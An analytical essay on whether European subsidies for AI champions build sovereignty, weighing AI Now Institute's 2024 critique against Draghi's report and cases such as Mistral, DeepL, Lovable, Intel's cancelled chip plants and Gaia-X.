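# Do subsidies for European AI champions build sovereignty? The claim and AI Now's critique

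## The claim about AI champions and the report that disputed it

European governments and the European Union (EU) spend public money on European artificial intelligence (AI) companies. They do this partly for economic growth and partly to reduce dependence on a few American firms, which supply most of Europe's cloud computing and many of its AI models. An AI champion is a European AI company that governments favour with money, contracts or lighter rules so that it can compete worldwide. Mistral AI in France is the usual example, and Aleph Alpha in Germany was another until 2024, when it turned away from training its own models. Support for such companies is a form of industrial policy, in which governments build up chosen industries through subsidies, public purchasing, public investment or regulation.

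The argument that champions will free Europe from American technology has three steps. Public money creates strong European AI companies, these companies replace American suppliers, and Europe thereby gains control over technology it used to rent. Any of these steps can fail. A subsidised company may never grow, or it may grow and still rent its computers from Amazon. It may also win European customers who then find it as hard to leave as their previous American supplier.

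AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024), a collection of essays from an American research organisation, attacks this reasoning, above all its middle step. Several contributors feared that the money would enrich the American companies it was meant to counter. The dispute continues. In 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, unveiled a Tech Sovereignty Package that promises support for AI and chip-making firms, although the Centre for European Reform (2026) considers new rules for cloud computing its centrepiece.

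### The claim in its 2024 form

The political setting was *The future of European competitiveness* (Draghi, 2024), a report that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, wrote at the request of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Draghi named digital technology as the main reason European productivity has fallen behind American productivity. He reported that American developers had produced about 70% of foundation models (large models on which other software builds) since 2017. Three American "hyperscalers" (very large cloud companies) held over 65% of the European cloud market, while the largest European operator held 2%. Of the world's funding for AI start-ups, 61% went to American companies and 6% to companies in the EU.

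Draghi drew different conclusions for different layers of the AI stack. The bottom layer is chips, mostly Nvidia's. Data centres house the chips, and cloud companies rent out the computing power. Developers use that power to train models, and other companies build applications on the models, such as a translation service or a tool for designing car parts. A company at one layer usually has to buy from the layer beneath.

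Draghi judged it "too late" to build systematic challengers to the American cloud providers, because the investment would drain money from sectors where Europe has better prospects. He thought EU companies could still "carve out a leading position in selected segments" of AI, such as autonomous robotics, where Europe accounts for around 22% of worldwide activity. Draghi, who made the most authoritative case for European AI, therefore accepted that the cloud services beneath it would stay largely American, except in a protected market for security-sensitive customers.

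Draghi therefore recommended that the EU greatly increase the share of its public supercomputing that goes to training AI models. Public centres could give small companies free computing time in exchange for equity options, royalties or dividends. Companies in ten sectors, from cars to healthcare, could join a plan that offered EU funding for model development and some exemptions from competition rules. These proposals were a small part of his programme. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness* puts the extra investment he wanted across the whole economy at €750–800 billion a year, or 4–5% of EU GDP.

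The Commission had already begun spending on AI start-ups. The European Commission's *Commission launches AI innovation package to support Artificial Intelligence startups and SMEs* (2024), a press release of 24 January, outlines the plans. Under the "AI factories" initiative, the EU would buy, upgrade and run supercomputers dedicated to AI, and give start-ups access to them and help with programming and testing. A second initiative, GenAI4EU, would support new applications of generative AI in 14 groups of industries and in the public sector. The Commission expected the package to generate around €4 billion of additional public and private investment until 2027.

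The AI Now collection gives different figures. The economist Cecilia Rikap counts €3.3 billion for the AI factories and half a billion for GenAI4EU, while the editors put the whole package at €3 billion. The sum is modest by any of these counts. Rikap notes that Microsoft alone announced $4.7 billion of cloud and AI investment in Italy over two years.

Neither Draghi nor the Commission set out the full three-step claim. Draghi warned against defending "national champions" that stifle competition, and wanted industrial policy to support sectors rather than companies. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, called his approach "hardly an unconditional endorsement" of European champions. The Commission's press release does not contain the word "sovereignty". Much of the promise of control came from the companies. Aleph Alpha advertised a "sovereign full-stack solution", and a co-founder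 of Mistral told an interviewer that its software gave customers sovereign control over their data. The strongest form of the claim therefore combines Draghi's diagnosis of dependence, the Commission's money and the companies' sales pitch.

### Four things that sovereignty can mean

Technological sovereignty usually means the ability to use, control and replace the technology one relies on without another state's or company's permission. This definition is too loose to test whether a subsidy builds sovereignty. In the opening chapter of the AI Now Institute collection, the editors complain that people use "sovereignty" interchangeably with state sovereignty, data sovereignty and strategic autonomy, which sometimes have contradictory implications for what a sovereign technology would look like. People use the word for at least four aims.

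One is legal control over data, meaning whose courts and agencies can order a provider to hand over a customer's files. An American cloud company remains subject to American law even when it stores those files in Frankfurt. Draghi's answer was the "sovereign cloud", in which European providers use American cloud technology but control encryption and security themselves. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he ranked such arrangements second best, since the core technology still comes from outside the EU and vulnerabilities remain.

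Continuity of supply is a separate worry, because the foreign company, or the government with power over it, could decide to withdraw the service. Draghi wanted to protect supply by keeping trade barriers with the United States low, so that Europeans would retain access to the newest models and processors. That works only as long as the US government cooperates. Five months before his report, Draghi had warned in a speech, *Radical Change—Is What Is Needed* (2024), that other regions' policies were at worst "designed to make us permanently dependent on them".

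An OECD paper on competition lists what keeps cloud customers from switching supplier: fees for moving data out, poor compatibility between rival services, and incentives to buy more from the same provider. None of these depends on the provider's nationality, so a European cloud company with the same contract terms would be just as hard to leave.

The remaining aim is to keep profits, ownership and skilled jobs in Europe. Draghi counted 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that became worth over a billion dollars. Forty of them moved their headquarters abroad, the vast majority to the United States.

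A government can have some of these without the others. A ministry that runs a freely downloadable American model on its own machines keeps legal control of its data, and nobody abroad can switch the model off, but no European AI company earns anything from it. A French start-up that sells through Microsoft's cloud may keep some profit in Europe while its customers' data stays within reach of American law. Only the aim of keeping profit in Europe requires a European company by definition. For legal control, continuity and switching, a champion is one option among several, and a government has to justify its cost against the alternatives.

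*Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness* (2025), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, describes such a targeted approach. The EU might build its own alternatives only in the most sensitive parts of the supply chain, where the partner is untrustworthy or the dependence one-sided, and where other solutions, such as foreign firms' sovereign clouds, demonstrably fall short. The alternatives would also need a viable business case or an ongoing subsidy that the public can afford. Even then, CERRE expects some loss of competitiveness.

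### What AI Now published

The AI Now Institute studies the concentration of power in the technology industry, and had earlier worked on computing power, antitrust and what it calls AI nationalism. Its collection on Europe came out on 16 October 2024, five weeks after Draghi's report. Warso (2024), one of the contributors, announced it the same day in *Toward Public Digital Infrastructure*. Frederike Kaltheuner, Leevi Saari, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West edited the collection and wrote the opening chapter. Other people wrote the remaining eleven chapters, so claims attributed to AI Now are often the view of a single outside author.

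Rikap's essay opens a group of chapters on why Europe wants AI. In the others, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra writes about how big technology companies use their size to pre-empt rivals, Fieke Jansen and Michelle Thorne write about climate, and Sarah Chander and Seda Gürses write about policing and borders. A second group covers policy tools. Margarida Silva and Jeroen Merk examine the conditions missing from the EU's chip subsidies, and the Green member of the European Parliament Kim van Sparrentak and her adviser Simona de Heer discuss public procurement. Burcu Kilic writes about trade, and Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla writes about open source. The last chapters cover alternatives. Francesca Bria proposes the EuroStack, a European-controlled infrastructure from chips to public services. The journalist Mark Scott interviews Francesco Bonfiglio, former head of the European cloud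 project Gaia-X, and Zuzanna Warso argues for publicly owned digital infrastructure.

The editors say that these authors differ in stance and politics but agree that past approaches are "not fit for purpose". The volume is therefore written by critics, at least one of whom has a commercial stake. Bonfiglio now runs a company that brings together European cloud providers.

AI Now Institute condensed the collection into seven recommendations:

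1. Base AI spending on a vision of the public interest, and start by examining whether investment in AI brings the benefits that its promoters promise.
2. Design industrial policy so that, at minimum, it does not worsen the concentration of power in the AI stack.
3. Take seriously the conflict between large-scale AI and Europe's climate goals.
4. Attach conditions on accountability, climate and labour to public money and other public resources, a practice known as conditionality.
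5. Stop promoting AI uncritically in sensitive areas such as welfare services.
6. Enforce regulation boldly alongside the investment.
7. Consider what European trade and industrial policy does to the rest of the world.

Most of this would matter even if every euro stayed in Europe. Only the recommendation on concentrated power bears directly on champions, and the main tools for acting on it are conditions and enforcement.

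The call for a public-interest vision is a more fundamental criticism, because it puts the goals themselves in doubt. In 1994 the economist Paul Krugman called competitiveness "a dangerous obsession" and said the term was meaningless when applied to national economies. He was responding to Jacques Delors, then Commission president, who had blamed Europe's economic troubles on too little investment in high technology. The editors apply the objection to AI, writing that countries do not compete like players on a field and that it is rarely obvious who the players are or what the game should be. *Deconstructing Draghi* (2025), from the centre-left think tank FEPS, similarly complains that the word is ambiguous, since one could read the EU's enormous trade surplus as a sign that it has no competitiveness problem.

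Draghi had already answered this objection. In his April speech he summarised Krugman's view that growth comes from raising productivity, which benefits everyone, rather than from taking other countries' share. He conceded that Europe's record after the sovereign debt crisis, when its countries tried to lower wage costs relative to one another, seemed to prove Krugman right. But he blamed Europe's focus rather than the concept of competitiveness. He said Europeans had treated each other as the competition while other regions stopped playing by the rules. His September report made productivity growth the aim and rejected a zero-sum contest for market share.

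The editors do not address this reply, which weakens their use of Krugman against Draghi's programme as a whole. Their argument is stronger on AI. Draghi's evidence that Europe is behind in AI consists largely of shares of models, markets and funding, and he acknowledged that estimates of AI's effect on overall productivity were still uncertain.

Summaries of the collection can state its thesis more strongly than its editors do. The Green Web Foundation's *What should Europe's nascent industrial policy for AI mean?*, from a contributor's own organisation, refers to a "current trajectory of further entrenching big tech's dominance", as if that outcome were already established. In the AI Now Institute's opening chapter, the editors see "a real risk" that public money will flow mainly to the companies that already dominate, unless policymakers reckon with concentrated power. They argue that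 the lack of a clear public purpose makes this more likely, along with incoherent or insufficient spending and a shift of budgets towards surveillance and punitive technology. The AI Now Institute was more tentative still when it announced the project in July 2024, writing that industrial policy "may eventually end up strengthening" AI monopolies.

Rikap, by contrast, predicts that the Commission's policy "will backfire" because start-ups that train their models on public supercomputers will still have to sell through the American cloud providers. She doesn't want a European champion to replace those providers either, and thinks the idea is unrealistic. She objects to tech giants of any nationality because they profit from knowledge and data that many others produce, so even a champion that met all of Draghi's hopes would, in her view, be the wrong result.

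The editors' warning and Rikap's forecast need different evidence. A few cases in which European subsidies ended up with dominant companies would establish a risk, and better conditions on the money might reduce it. Rikap's forecast is right only if this is the normal outcome, so several publicly supported European companies that built a lasting business outside the hyperscalers' clouds would be strong evidence against it.

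## How money for European AI firms can reach American cloud companies

Public money can reach an American cloud company without any government paying it directly. A European start-up that wins a grant must buy computing power, and if it grows it will also need investors, customers and perhaps a company to acquire it. At each step an American company, though not always a cloud company, may receive a payment or a stake. The kind of sovereignty Europe gives up depends on the step.

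### Rikap's core and periphery

Rikap's forecast that EU policy will backfire is based on a model of the AI industry in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google form the core, because they control data, computing infrastructure and the channels through which AI reaches customers. Start-ups form a "turbulent periphery" around them, each competing to supply one component, such as a model or an application. Individual start-ups come and go, but most rent computing from the core and sell through it, so more start-ups mean more cloud customers, whichever start-up wins. Rikap concludes that the cloud companies welcome this competition, and that a policy that creates more European start-ups enlarges their market.

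Microsoft, Amazon and Google can steer AI start-ups without owning them, but they also invest heavily in them. In her essay for the AI Now Institute, Rikap reports that the three supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that investors put into generative AI start-ups in 2023. European corporations also back American start-ups. Of the companies that had received venture capital from SAP, the German business software group, by February 2024, 59% were in the United States and 11% in Germany. These percentages count companies, so they do not show how much of SAP's money went to the United States.

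Rikap still held this view in *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants*, a 2026 interview with Green European Journal, where she complains that public debate dwells on AI agents and loud founders such as Elon Musk and so misses the roots of corporate power. Her model explains why a subsidy might help the hyperscalers, but not by how much. In her model, a start-up that spends 5% of its revenue on American cloud and one that spends 60% both belong to the periphery, yet pose very different problems for a government that wants to keep its money in Europe.

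### AI Now's sample of start-ups

The AI Now collection examines eleven prominent AI companies, six of them French, four German and one Finnish. By September 2024 they had raised about $3.3 billion of venture capital, more than half of which went to Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. The collection takes each funding round from FactSet, a financial data company, and divides the sum equally among the round's investors. It then traces the companies' computing suppliers from public sources and identifies the chips those suppliers used.

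They found more variety than in the United States. The money came from local billionaires, national development banks, large industrial companies, corporate venture funds and American venture capital. Some start-ups also avoided depending on one hyperscaler by combining public supercomputers, several clouds and "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. But most of the computing clusters, whoever owned them, ran on Nvidia chips. The editors also argue that the variety disappears once a company seeks customers worldwide, because "the path to profitability goes through Big Tech". They support this with examples, chiefly Mistral's partnership with Microsoft and Silo AI's models on Google Cloud, but don't count how many companies it applies to.

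Eleven well-known companies cannot represent a sector that has over 4,100 start-ups by a Commission report's count. The equal split also understates the share of lead investors, who may provide 20–50% of a round by the editors' own estimate. The editors knew the names of computing suppliers but not the size of the bills, so a company that rents nearly everything from Amazon looks the same as one that rents a little. Apart from investments by public banks, the sample does not record state support, so it can describe the market a subsidised company enters but cannot be used to trace where a subsidy goes.

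### Buying chips and computing

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. A start-up can buy them, rent them from a hyperscaler or a neocloud, or apply for time on a public supercomputer. Nvidia usually makes money whichever option the start-up chooses.

*Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (Saari and Wu, 2026), a study for Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, examined 19 European providers of AI computing. About 78% had strategic partnerships with Nvidia, which gave them preferential access to chips and in some cases investment. Saari and Wu consider it only a slight exaggeration to say that Europe, in pursuing AI sovereignty, is shifting its dependence from American cloud companies to Nvidia. Saari also co-edited the AI Now collection, so the study develops the collection's argument and is not an independent test of it.

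Dependence on a chip supplier is milder than dependence on a cloud provider. A European operator that owns its Nvidia chips controls the data on them and can keep using them if relations with Washington worsen. But the chips eventually need replacing, and Nvidia releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months, which lowers the value of the old one before its owner has paid off the debt. Saari and Wu warn that the EU's planned "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, could open in 2027–28 with a type of chip that the asset manager Brookfield expects to be phased out by 2028. They suggest that public buyers diversify their suppliers and choose chips slightly behind the newest, which cost much less.

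Mistral is the best evidence that a European champion can avoid renting from a hyperscaler. According to *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, a blog post by the software company Kilo, Mistral has borrowed €722 million for data centres with Nvidia chips. It planned to open one near Paris around June 2026, and a €1.2 billion site in Sweden is due in 2027. Work that Mistral runs on its own sites need not pass through an American cloud. However, Mistral still pays Nvidia for the chips, and few other start-ups could borrow on that scale.

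Public supercomputers also let companies avoid the hyperscalers, but mainly during training. Afterwards the model has to answer users' requests day and night, which is called inference. Saari and Wu use the term "handover blindness" for funding training on European machines while overlooking that the finished model will run on American clouds. The obvious remedy is European computing for inference, but the economics are unfavourable. Neoclouds borrow to buy chips and must keep them almost constantly busy to repay the loans, so many of the largest rent capacity to the hyperscalers they hoped to challenge. Hyperscalers also pay data-centre owners less for space, on average about 25% less than wholesale customers and 50% less than retail ones.

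Other start-ups buy access to an American model instead of training their own. Kaltheuner and Saari, two of the AI Now editors, discuss these companies in a series of essays that began with *What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like* (2026). They test the assumption that European AI companies and their investors naturally share Europe's strategic interests. Their main example, in *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (2026), is Lovable, a Swedish company whose users build websites and apps by describing them to a chatbot. Lovable sends users' prompts to models from Anthropic and Google. In June 2026 it announced a deal with Google Cloud, under which it expected its use of that cloud to grow fivefold.

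Such a company gives up part of its profit and has little control over its supply. Anthropic can change its prices, and that same June the US government ordered it to cut off foreign access to two advanced models. A supplier can also become a rival. In April, images posted online appeared to show that Anthropic had made an app builder much like Lovable's.

Lovable has nevertheless kept growing. Everything-PR's *Lovable AI for PR and Comms Teams* (2026) puts its valuation at $13.3 billion in August, about twice the figure Kaltheuner and Saari gave in June. That counts against the fear that Lovable will soon be displaced, but it doesn't show how much of the company's revenue goes to its suppliers. Kaltheuner and Saari believe supplier costs take a "substantial share" of revenue at similar companies, but they give no figure for Lovable.

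AI Now concedes that the most serious counterargument involves open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A start-up could host one itself and stop paying an American developer for each request. But it would still depend on a few laboratories to keep releasing good models, and would need somewhere to run them.

### Raising growth capital

Grants seldom pay for worldwide expansion, so promising start-ups turn to private investors. In return for their money, investors get a claim on the company's future profits and some influence over its decisions, so Europe risks losing ownership of the company.

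Google is connected to Lovable as an investor, cloud provider and model supplier. CapitalG, an investment arm of Google's parent company, and the American firm Menlo Ventures led Lovable's $330 million funding round, according to The Next Web's *Lovable CEO says Europe’s AI startups have a confidence problem*. Kaltheuner and Saari argue that Google has a motive to use the investment to steer Lovable towards its own Gemini models and those of Anthropic, in which it also holds a large stake. The motive is clear, but they do not show that Google has acted on it.

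Public money is subject to these pressures too. The EU has a small budget and relies on private finance to multiply it, for instance when the European Investment Bank Group invests in venture capital funds. These funds generally want companies that grow fast and can be sold within a few years, but a government that wants a domestic supplier for decades needs more patient owners.

Some European investors can keep an AI company from coming under American control. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, put €1.3 billion into Mistral's €1.7 billion round and took a seat on its strategic committee, according to Kilo. Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, backed Aleph Alpha. Development banks and wealthy individuals play a similar part. But there are few such investors, which gives them power over governments. A billionaire or an industrial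 group may attach conditions to its cooperation, instead of the state attaching conditions to its money.

### Reaching customers through the hyperscalers

Large companies often buy AI through the cloud provider they already use. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each run a marketplace that lists their own models alongside other developers' models. A customer can pay for a model under its existing contract and run it in the same cloud as its data. The model's developer gains customers it could hardly reach alone, and the cloud provider earns money from the computing.

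Mistral took this route in February 2024, when it offered its Mistral Large model first on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Britain's competition authority looked into the partnership and concluded that merger rules did not apply. Mistral still sells through Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS), but its data centres now let it offer customers an alternative. A customer that picks Mistral's own service sends no money to a hyperscaler.

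DeepL, a German translation company, instead moved towards an American cloud provider. It had trained its own models in a Swedish data centre, processed customers' texts on its own servers in Germany and Iceland, and advertised this as a reason to trust it. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would also start using AWS. Sifted's *‘Europe is a digital colony’* (2026) quotes an apparent customer who had picked DeepL because it was "a German company, on German infrastructure, under German law". DeepL remains German and still owns its models, so the main loss is legal control over the data that AWS handles.

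Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, explain DeepL's move to AWS as a business necessity. Multinational customers want the same fast service everywhere, and DeepL's new live voice translation would be too slow if speech had to travel to Sweden and back. A listing on Amazon's marketplace would also put DeepL in front of Amazon's customers. Building its own data centres would have put the company heavily in debt in the year it planned to go public. Kaltheuner and Saari partly infer these motives. If they are right, a grant would have kept DeepL off AWS only if it had paid for a worldwide network.

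SAP offers German customers a service called "OpenAI for Germany", which it markets as sovereign. The service runs on Microsoft's Azure, according to Kaltheuner and Saari, so a European champion brings business to both an American AI developer and an American cloud company. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys the "sovereign" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. It concludes that the products can increase domestic control, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on these companies.

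European clouds could offer a way around the marketplaces if they served equally good models. The leading American developers do not let European clouds host their proprietary models, which leaves the open-weight ones. The largest of these tie up expensive chips even when demand is low. A hyperscaler can use idle chips for its own tasks, but a European provider has to absorb the loss. When Kaltheuner and Saari checked in June 2026, the largest model at the German provider IONOS was one that had last led its field in mid-2024. Scaleway in France had one that was near the frontier in late 2025. The older models put customers off, and the lack of customers makes the providers hesitate to buy chips for newer ones.

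### Being bought or changing course

Silo AI, the Finnish company in the AI Now sample, developed models for the Nordic languages. AMD, an American chip designer that competes with Nvidia, completed its purchase of the company in August 2024. AI Now lists Silo AI at $665 million, although it had raised only $10 million of venture capital. Its shareholders did well from the sale, and its engineers did not have to leave Finland, but later profits belong to AMD. The case supports the worry about American ownership better than the worry about cloud companies. The purchase may even slightly weaken Nvidia's position in the chip market, since AMD wanted Silo AI's expertise to get more AI models running on its own chips.

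In 2024 Aleph Alpha switched from training models to helping companies and public authorities use AI. This kept a German company in business but removed one of the few European alternatives among model developers. In April 2026 Aleph Alpha and its buyer, the Canadian AI company Cohere, announced a plan to combine. Schwarz Group promised €500 million in financing, according to the official announcement, Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). By October, Sacra reports, Schwarz companies were leading a new funding round for Cohere, with Nvidia and the Canadian government among the other investors.

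Germany's government supports the deal. It plans to be an anchor customer and to give sovereign AI priority in public purchasing, The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports. German public contracts would then help a company run largely from Toronto. Whether that is a loss depends on the aim, because the deal moves ownership abroad but could give Europe and Canada a supplier outside the control of the largest American firms. Cohere and Aleph Alpha also intend to sell a product for highly regulated organisations with Schwarz Group, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as the lead backer of Cohere's funding round. Schwarz wants to become a European hyperscaler. If the product runs on its cloud, the takeover of a European AI company could bring business to a European cloud provider.

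A government could guard against such sales by taking shares in the companies it supports, or by requiring them to repay the money if a foreign buyer takes over. Either measure would make the companies less attractive to private investors, and growth capital is already scarce.

### Dependence with and without a subsidy

Most of this dependence would exist even if governments gave AI companies nothing. The Oxford Internet Institute notes that American hyperscalers' dominance of the European cloud market has deepened over the past five years. Barczentewicz, who argues in *Build, don't block* against sweeping restrictions in the EU's proposed cloud law, cites an April 2026 ranking by the research firm SemiAnalysis to show that the best rentable AI computing is not in Europe. DeepL's move to AWS and Lovable's use of American models are good evidence that the market pulls successful companies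 towards the hyperscalers, but Kaltheuner and Saari do not link either case to a subsidy, so the cases don't show that public money increased the dependence.

Suppose a start-up receives a €10 million grant and spends €5 million on salaries, €2 million on computing from a European provider and €3 million on an American cloud. An auditor would conclude that 30% of the grant went to an American cloud company. But how much the grant added to that company's revenue depends on how much the start-up would have spent there without it.

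| Without the grant, the start-up would have... | American cloud spending without the grant | American cloud spending with the grant | Change due to the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| dropped the project | €0 | €3 million | +€3 million |
| run the same project on private money | €3 million | €3 million | €0 |
| run it on private money, with all computing from the American cloud | €5 million | €3 million | −€2 million |

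The start-up spends the grant the same way in every row, yet the grant may increase the American company's revenue, leave it unchanged or reduce it. The American company could earn more if the start-up's product succeeds. If the finished product needs €2 million of American computing a year, five years of use will cost as much as the whole grant, although customers rather than taxpayers will pay. To find out which row is typical, a researcher would need the cloud bills of companies that won grants and of similar companies that narrowly missed them. The AI Now sample contains no such comparison.

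### Public investors and a data centre near Milan

Saari and Wu come closer to tracing public money to a hyperscaler, though the recipient is a property investment fund rather than an AI company. On 12 May 2025, the European Investment Fund, part of the European Investment Bank Group, and Italy's national development bank announced a joint €200 million investment in a data-centre fund run by the asset manager PIMCO. Both public investors presented their money as support for Europe's digital economy. Two days later, Apto, a PIMCO subsidiary, announced a €3.4 billion data centre in Lacchiarella, near Milan, which it called the largest in Italy.

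Apto has not named the tenant. Saari and Wu infer that it will be an American hyperscaler, because a project of this size normally needs a large customer to sign up in advance and they know of no European company big enough. Apto also says on its website that it specialises in building to hyperscalers' specifications. Saari and Wu consider three other possibilities unlikely but cannot rule them out: that the timing was a coincidence, that PIMCO would build without a customer in hand, or that Apto's design could suit several smaller tenants. Even if the whole €200 million went to Lacchiarella, it would cover about 6% of the cost, and PIMCO might have found that sum elsewhere. Kaltheuner and Saari later give the site as an example of public initiatives that end up with large AI companies as anchor customers, a firmer claim than the study's evidence supports.

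A hyperscaler tenant would not necessarily be bad for the public investors, who would earn a steady return that they could put into other projects. Some researchers also see a strategic benefit. In the podcast discussion *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026), the AI governance researcher Maximilian Negele argued that Europe should consider letting American companies build on its soil if European ones will not. European governments could then threaten to shut the data centres down if Washington restricted access to AI models. Kaltheuner doubted that this would offer enough protection, because the US administration has already made decisions that harm its own economy.

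## What the report would do instead, and the failures it learns from

The AI Now editors believe public money has already gone to dominant companies once, through Europe's subsidies for chip factories. They and their contributors draw lessons from those subsidies and from Gaia-X, an attempt to build a European cloud.

### The Chips Act and Intel

The Commission proposed the EU Chips Act in February 2022, after a shortage of microchips had severely disrupted German car production. The Act aimed to mobilise €43 billion, matched by a similar sum from private investors, and to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030.

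Intel, an American company, was by far the largest planned investor. In June 2023 it agreed to invest €30 billion in Magdeburg, after pressing the German government to raise its subsidy to €9.9 billion (Fortune, 2024). Poland offered another €1.7 billion for a second plant.

Margarida Silva and Jeroen Merk, of the Dutch research group SOMO, object mainly to how officials made these deals. In their chapter for the AI Now Institute, they report that SOMO asked the German government what conditions came with the money. The government refused to answer, arguing that disclosure would damage Intel's trust in it and so threaten relations with the United States, and that it would help other countries bidding for such companies. Silva and Merk also found in lobbying records that Intel had twenty meetings with senior Commission officials about the plans, around 15% of the total, while trade unions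 and environmental groups had none.

The Commission approved the Polish subsidy on 13 September 2024, and Intel paused both projects four days later. Intel's new chief executive cancelled them the following July, writing to staff that the company had "invested too much, too soon – without adequate demand" (Tan, *Lip-Bu Tan*, 2025). Intel had just reported a quarterly loss of $2.9 billion (Notes from Poland, *Intel to no longer move forward with planned new plant in Poland*, 2025).

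Germany's economics ministry said it had not paid out any of the subsidy, according to heise online's *Intel exit in Magdeburg*. The German deal is therefore a poor example of public money enriching a dominant company. Intel was also an odd choice for that argument, since Silva and Merk themselves say it had fallen behind in AI chips. Their conditions would not have saved the factory either, because a repayment clause cannot recover money that was never paid and a rule on wages does not bring in customers. They are right to complain about secrecy, because German taxpayers still don't know what Intel would have owed them. Irene Bertschek, an economist quoted in ZEW's *Intel’s Plans Cancelled Just in Time*, calls the promised sum "immensely high" and says the project was controversial from the start.

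The case is better evidence that relying on one large investor is dangerous. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s strategy for microchips* (2025) notes that a few big companies dominate the industry, so a single cancellation can disrupt the whole plan. The auditors think the EU is very unlikely to meet the 20% target and cite the Commission's forecast of 11.7% by 2030. That forecast dates from July 2024, before Intel's pause, so it may be too high if it counted on the two plants. Annemie Turtelboom, who led the audit, said Europe would have to roughly quadruple its capacity by 2030, according to Belga News Agency's *EU's microchip strategy "needs urgent reality check", says Court of Auditors*.

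The auditors also found that the Commission had skipped its usual impact assessment and had not fully analysed why the 2013 chip strategy fell short. European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but capacity elsewhere grew faster, so Europe's share declined.

### Gaia-X and the European share of the cloud

Gaia-X began in 2020 as an association to link cloud services across the EU. Francesco Bonfiglio, its former chief executive, says the members never agreed on its purpose. Some wanted a European hyperscaler, some wanted it to lobby for restrictions on American companies, and others wanted a body to set compulsory standards. Bonfiglio wanted a federation, in which many European providers would keep their own data centres but make their services compatible, so that together they could offer services none could provide alone.

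Microsoft and Amazon joined too. Bonfiglio, who was in charge, still thinks it was right to admit them and says competition rules required it. He puts most of the blame on others. In his view, the mistake was letting lobbyists inside and outside the association weaken its requirements. He says the Commission believed in Gaia-X but could not make a private association's rules the European standard. He also blames politicians for deciding how to build things instead of what Europe needed.

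To support his account, Bonfiglio says European providers' share of their home market fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020. The share did fall, but he overstates by how much. *European Cloud Providers Struggle to Reverse Market Share Losses* (2021), by the market research company Synergy Research Group, gives the same starting share but puts the share in late 2020 at just under 16%. Synergy's later *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) shows a fall from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, with the share level since then. Another Synergy estimate, in TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players*, is lower, at 13%.

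The dates matter more than the size of the error. Most of the fall came before Gaia-X could have had any effect, so the project neither caused nor reversed it. The journalist Mark Scott told Bonfiglio that the share was mostly unchanged since Gaia-X began. Bonfiglio disagreed, but Synergy's figures support Scott.

As with chips, Europe's cloud industry grew but fell behind, with European providers more than tripling their revenue between 2017 and 2024 while the market grew sixfold. Synergy's analyst John Dinsdale calls American investment of some €10 billion a quarter "an impossible hill to climb" for challengers. But a ministry that wants legal control of its files needs only one good European provider, which can exist at a market share of 15%. Market share is a better measure of how much profit stays in Europe than of legal control.

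### Conditions on public money

Silva and Merk propose writing public aims into the subsidy contract and publishing it. The government that pays would set the terms. For chips, this is usually a national government, since the auditors found that the Commission controls only about 10% of the public funding. But von Thun explains in *To Innovate or to Regulate?* that the Commission must approve large national subsidies. It could use that power to ask for common terms. Checking compliance would cost governments little compared with the subsidies, though companies would weigh the conditions against the subsidy.

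The report's model is the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Applicants had to present a workforce plan covering training, competitive wages and affordable childcare, and the government could withhold or reclaim the money if they broke their promises. It also gave preference to companies that agreed not to buy back their own shares for five years, but this preference was weak, and the defence company BAE Systems won a subsidy during a $2 billion buyback.

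Silva and Merk want firmer limits in Europe, and they use ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment company, as their example. SOMO calculates that ASML received €4.4 billion in tax rebates between 2014 and 2023. Over the same period, the company paid 80% of its profits to shareholders, most of them outside the EU. Even a world-leading European company may therefore do little to keep profits in Europe unless governments ask for something in return.

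For AI, Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla proposes that publicly funded projects release their work under open licences. A customer with a copy of the model could then keep running it after a foreign buyer took over the developer. But Amazon could also profit from hosting the model, so the condition does more to protect supply than to keep profits in Europe. Tiwari accepts that openness is not enough while computing remains so expensive, and also asks for public computing and tougher competition enforcement.

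Conditions may also drive applicants away. Intel could negotiate a larger subsidy from Germany because other countries wanted its factories, and a company in that position can also refuse demanding terms. The best counterexample is Intel's own acceptance of American money with conditions attached, of which it became the largest recipient. Common European terms would also stop member states from undercutting one another, although they would not bind the United States or South Korea. A start-up that needs supercomputer time has less bargaining power than Intel, but it can also refuse the terms if private investors offer money with fewer conditions.

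The American model changed in August 2025, when Intel and the US government agreed to turn $8.9 billion of promised support into a stake of about 10% in the company. They also cancelled the repayment and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. Silva and Merk had warned that it was unclear how the government would enforce its conditions, and in this case it gave some of them up. Taxpayers gain from the shares if Intel recovers, which a defender of conditions could call a condition of another kind, but the shares don't oblige Intel to train workers or build anything in a particular place.

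### Buying differently

Governments also support companies by buying from them. Kim van Sparrentak and Simona de Heer note that the Dutch government alone pays Microsoft hundreds of millions of euros. They want EU countries to redirect such spending to European suppliers, which would give small companies income and reassure private investors. The EU would have to make sustainability, social standards and privacy binding criteria in its procurement rules. Public buyers could also consider strategic autonomy and long-term control of the product.

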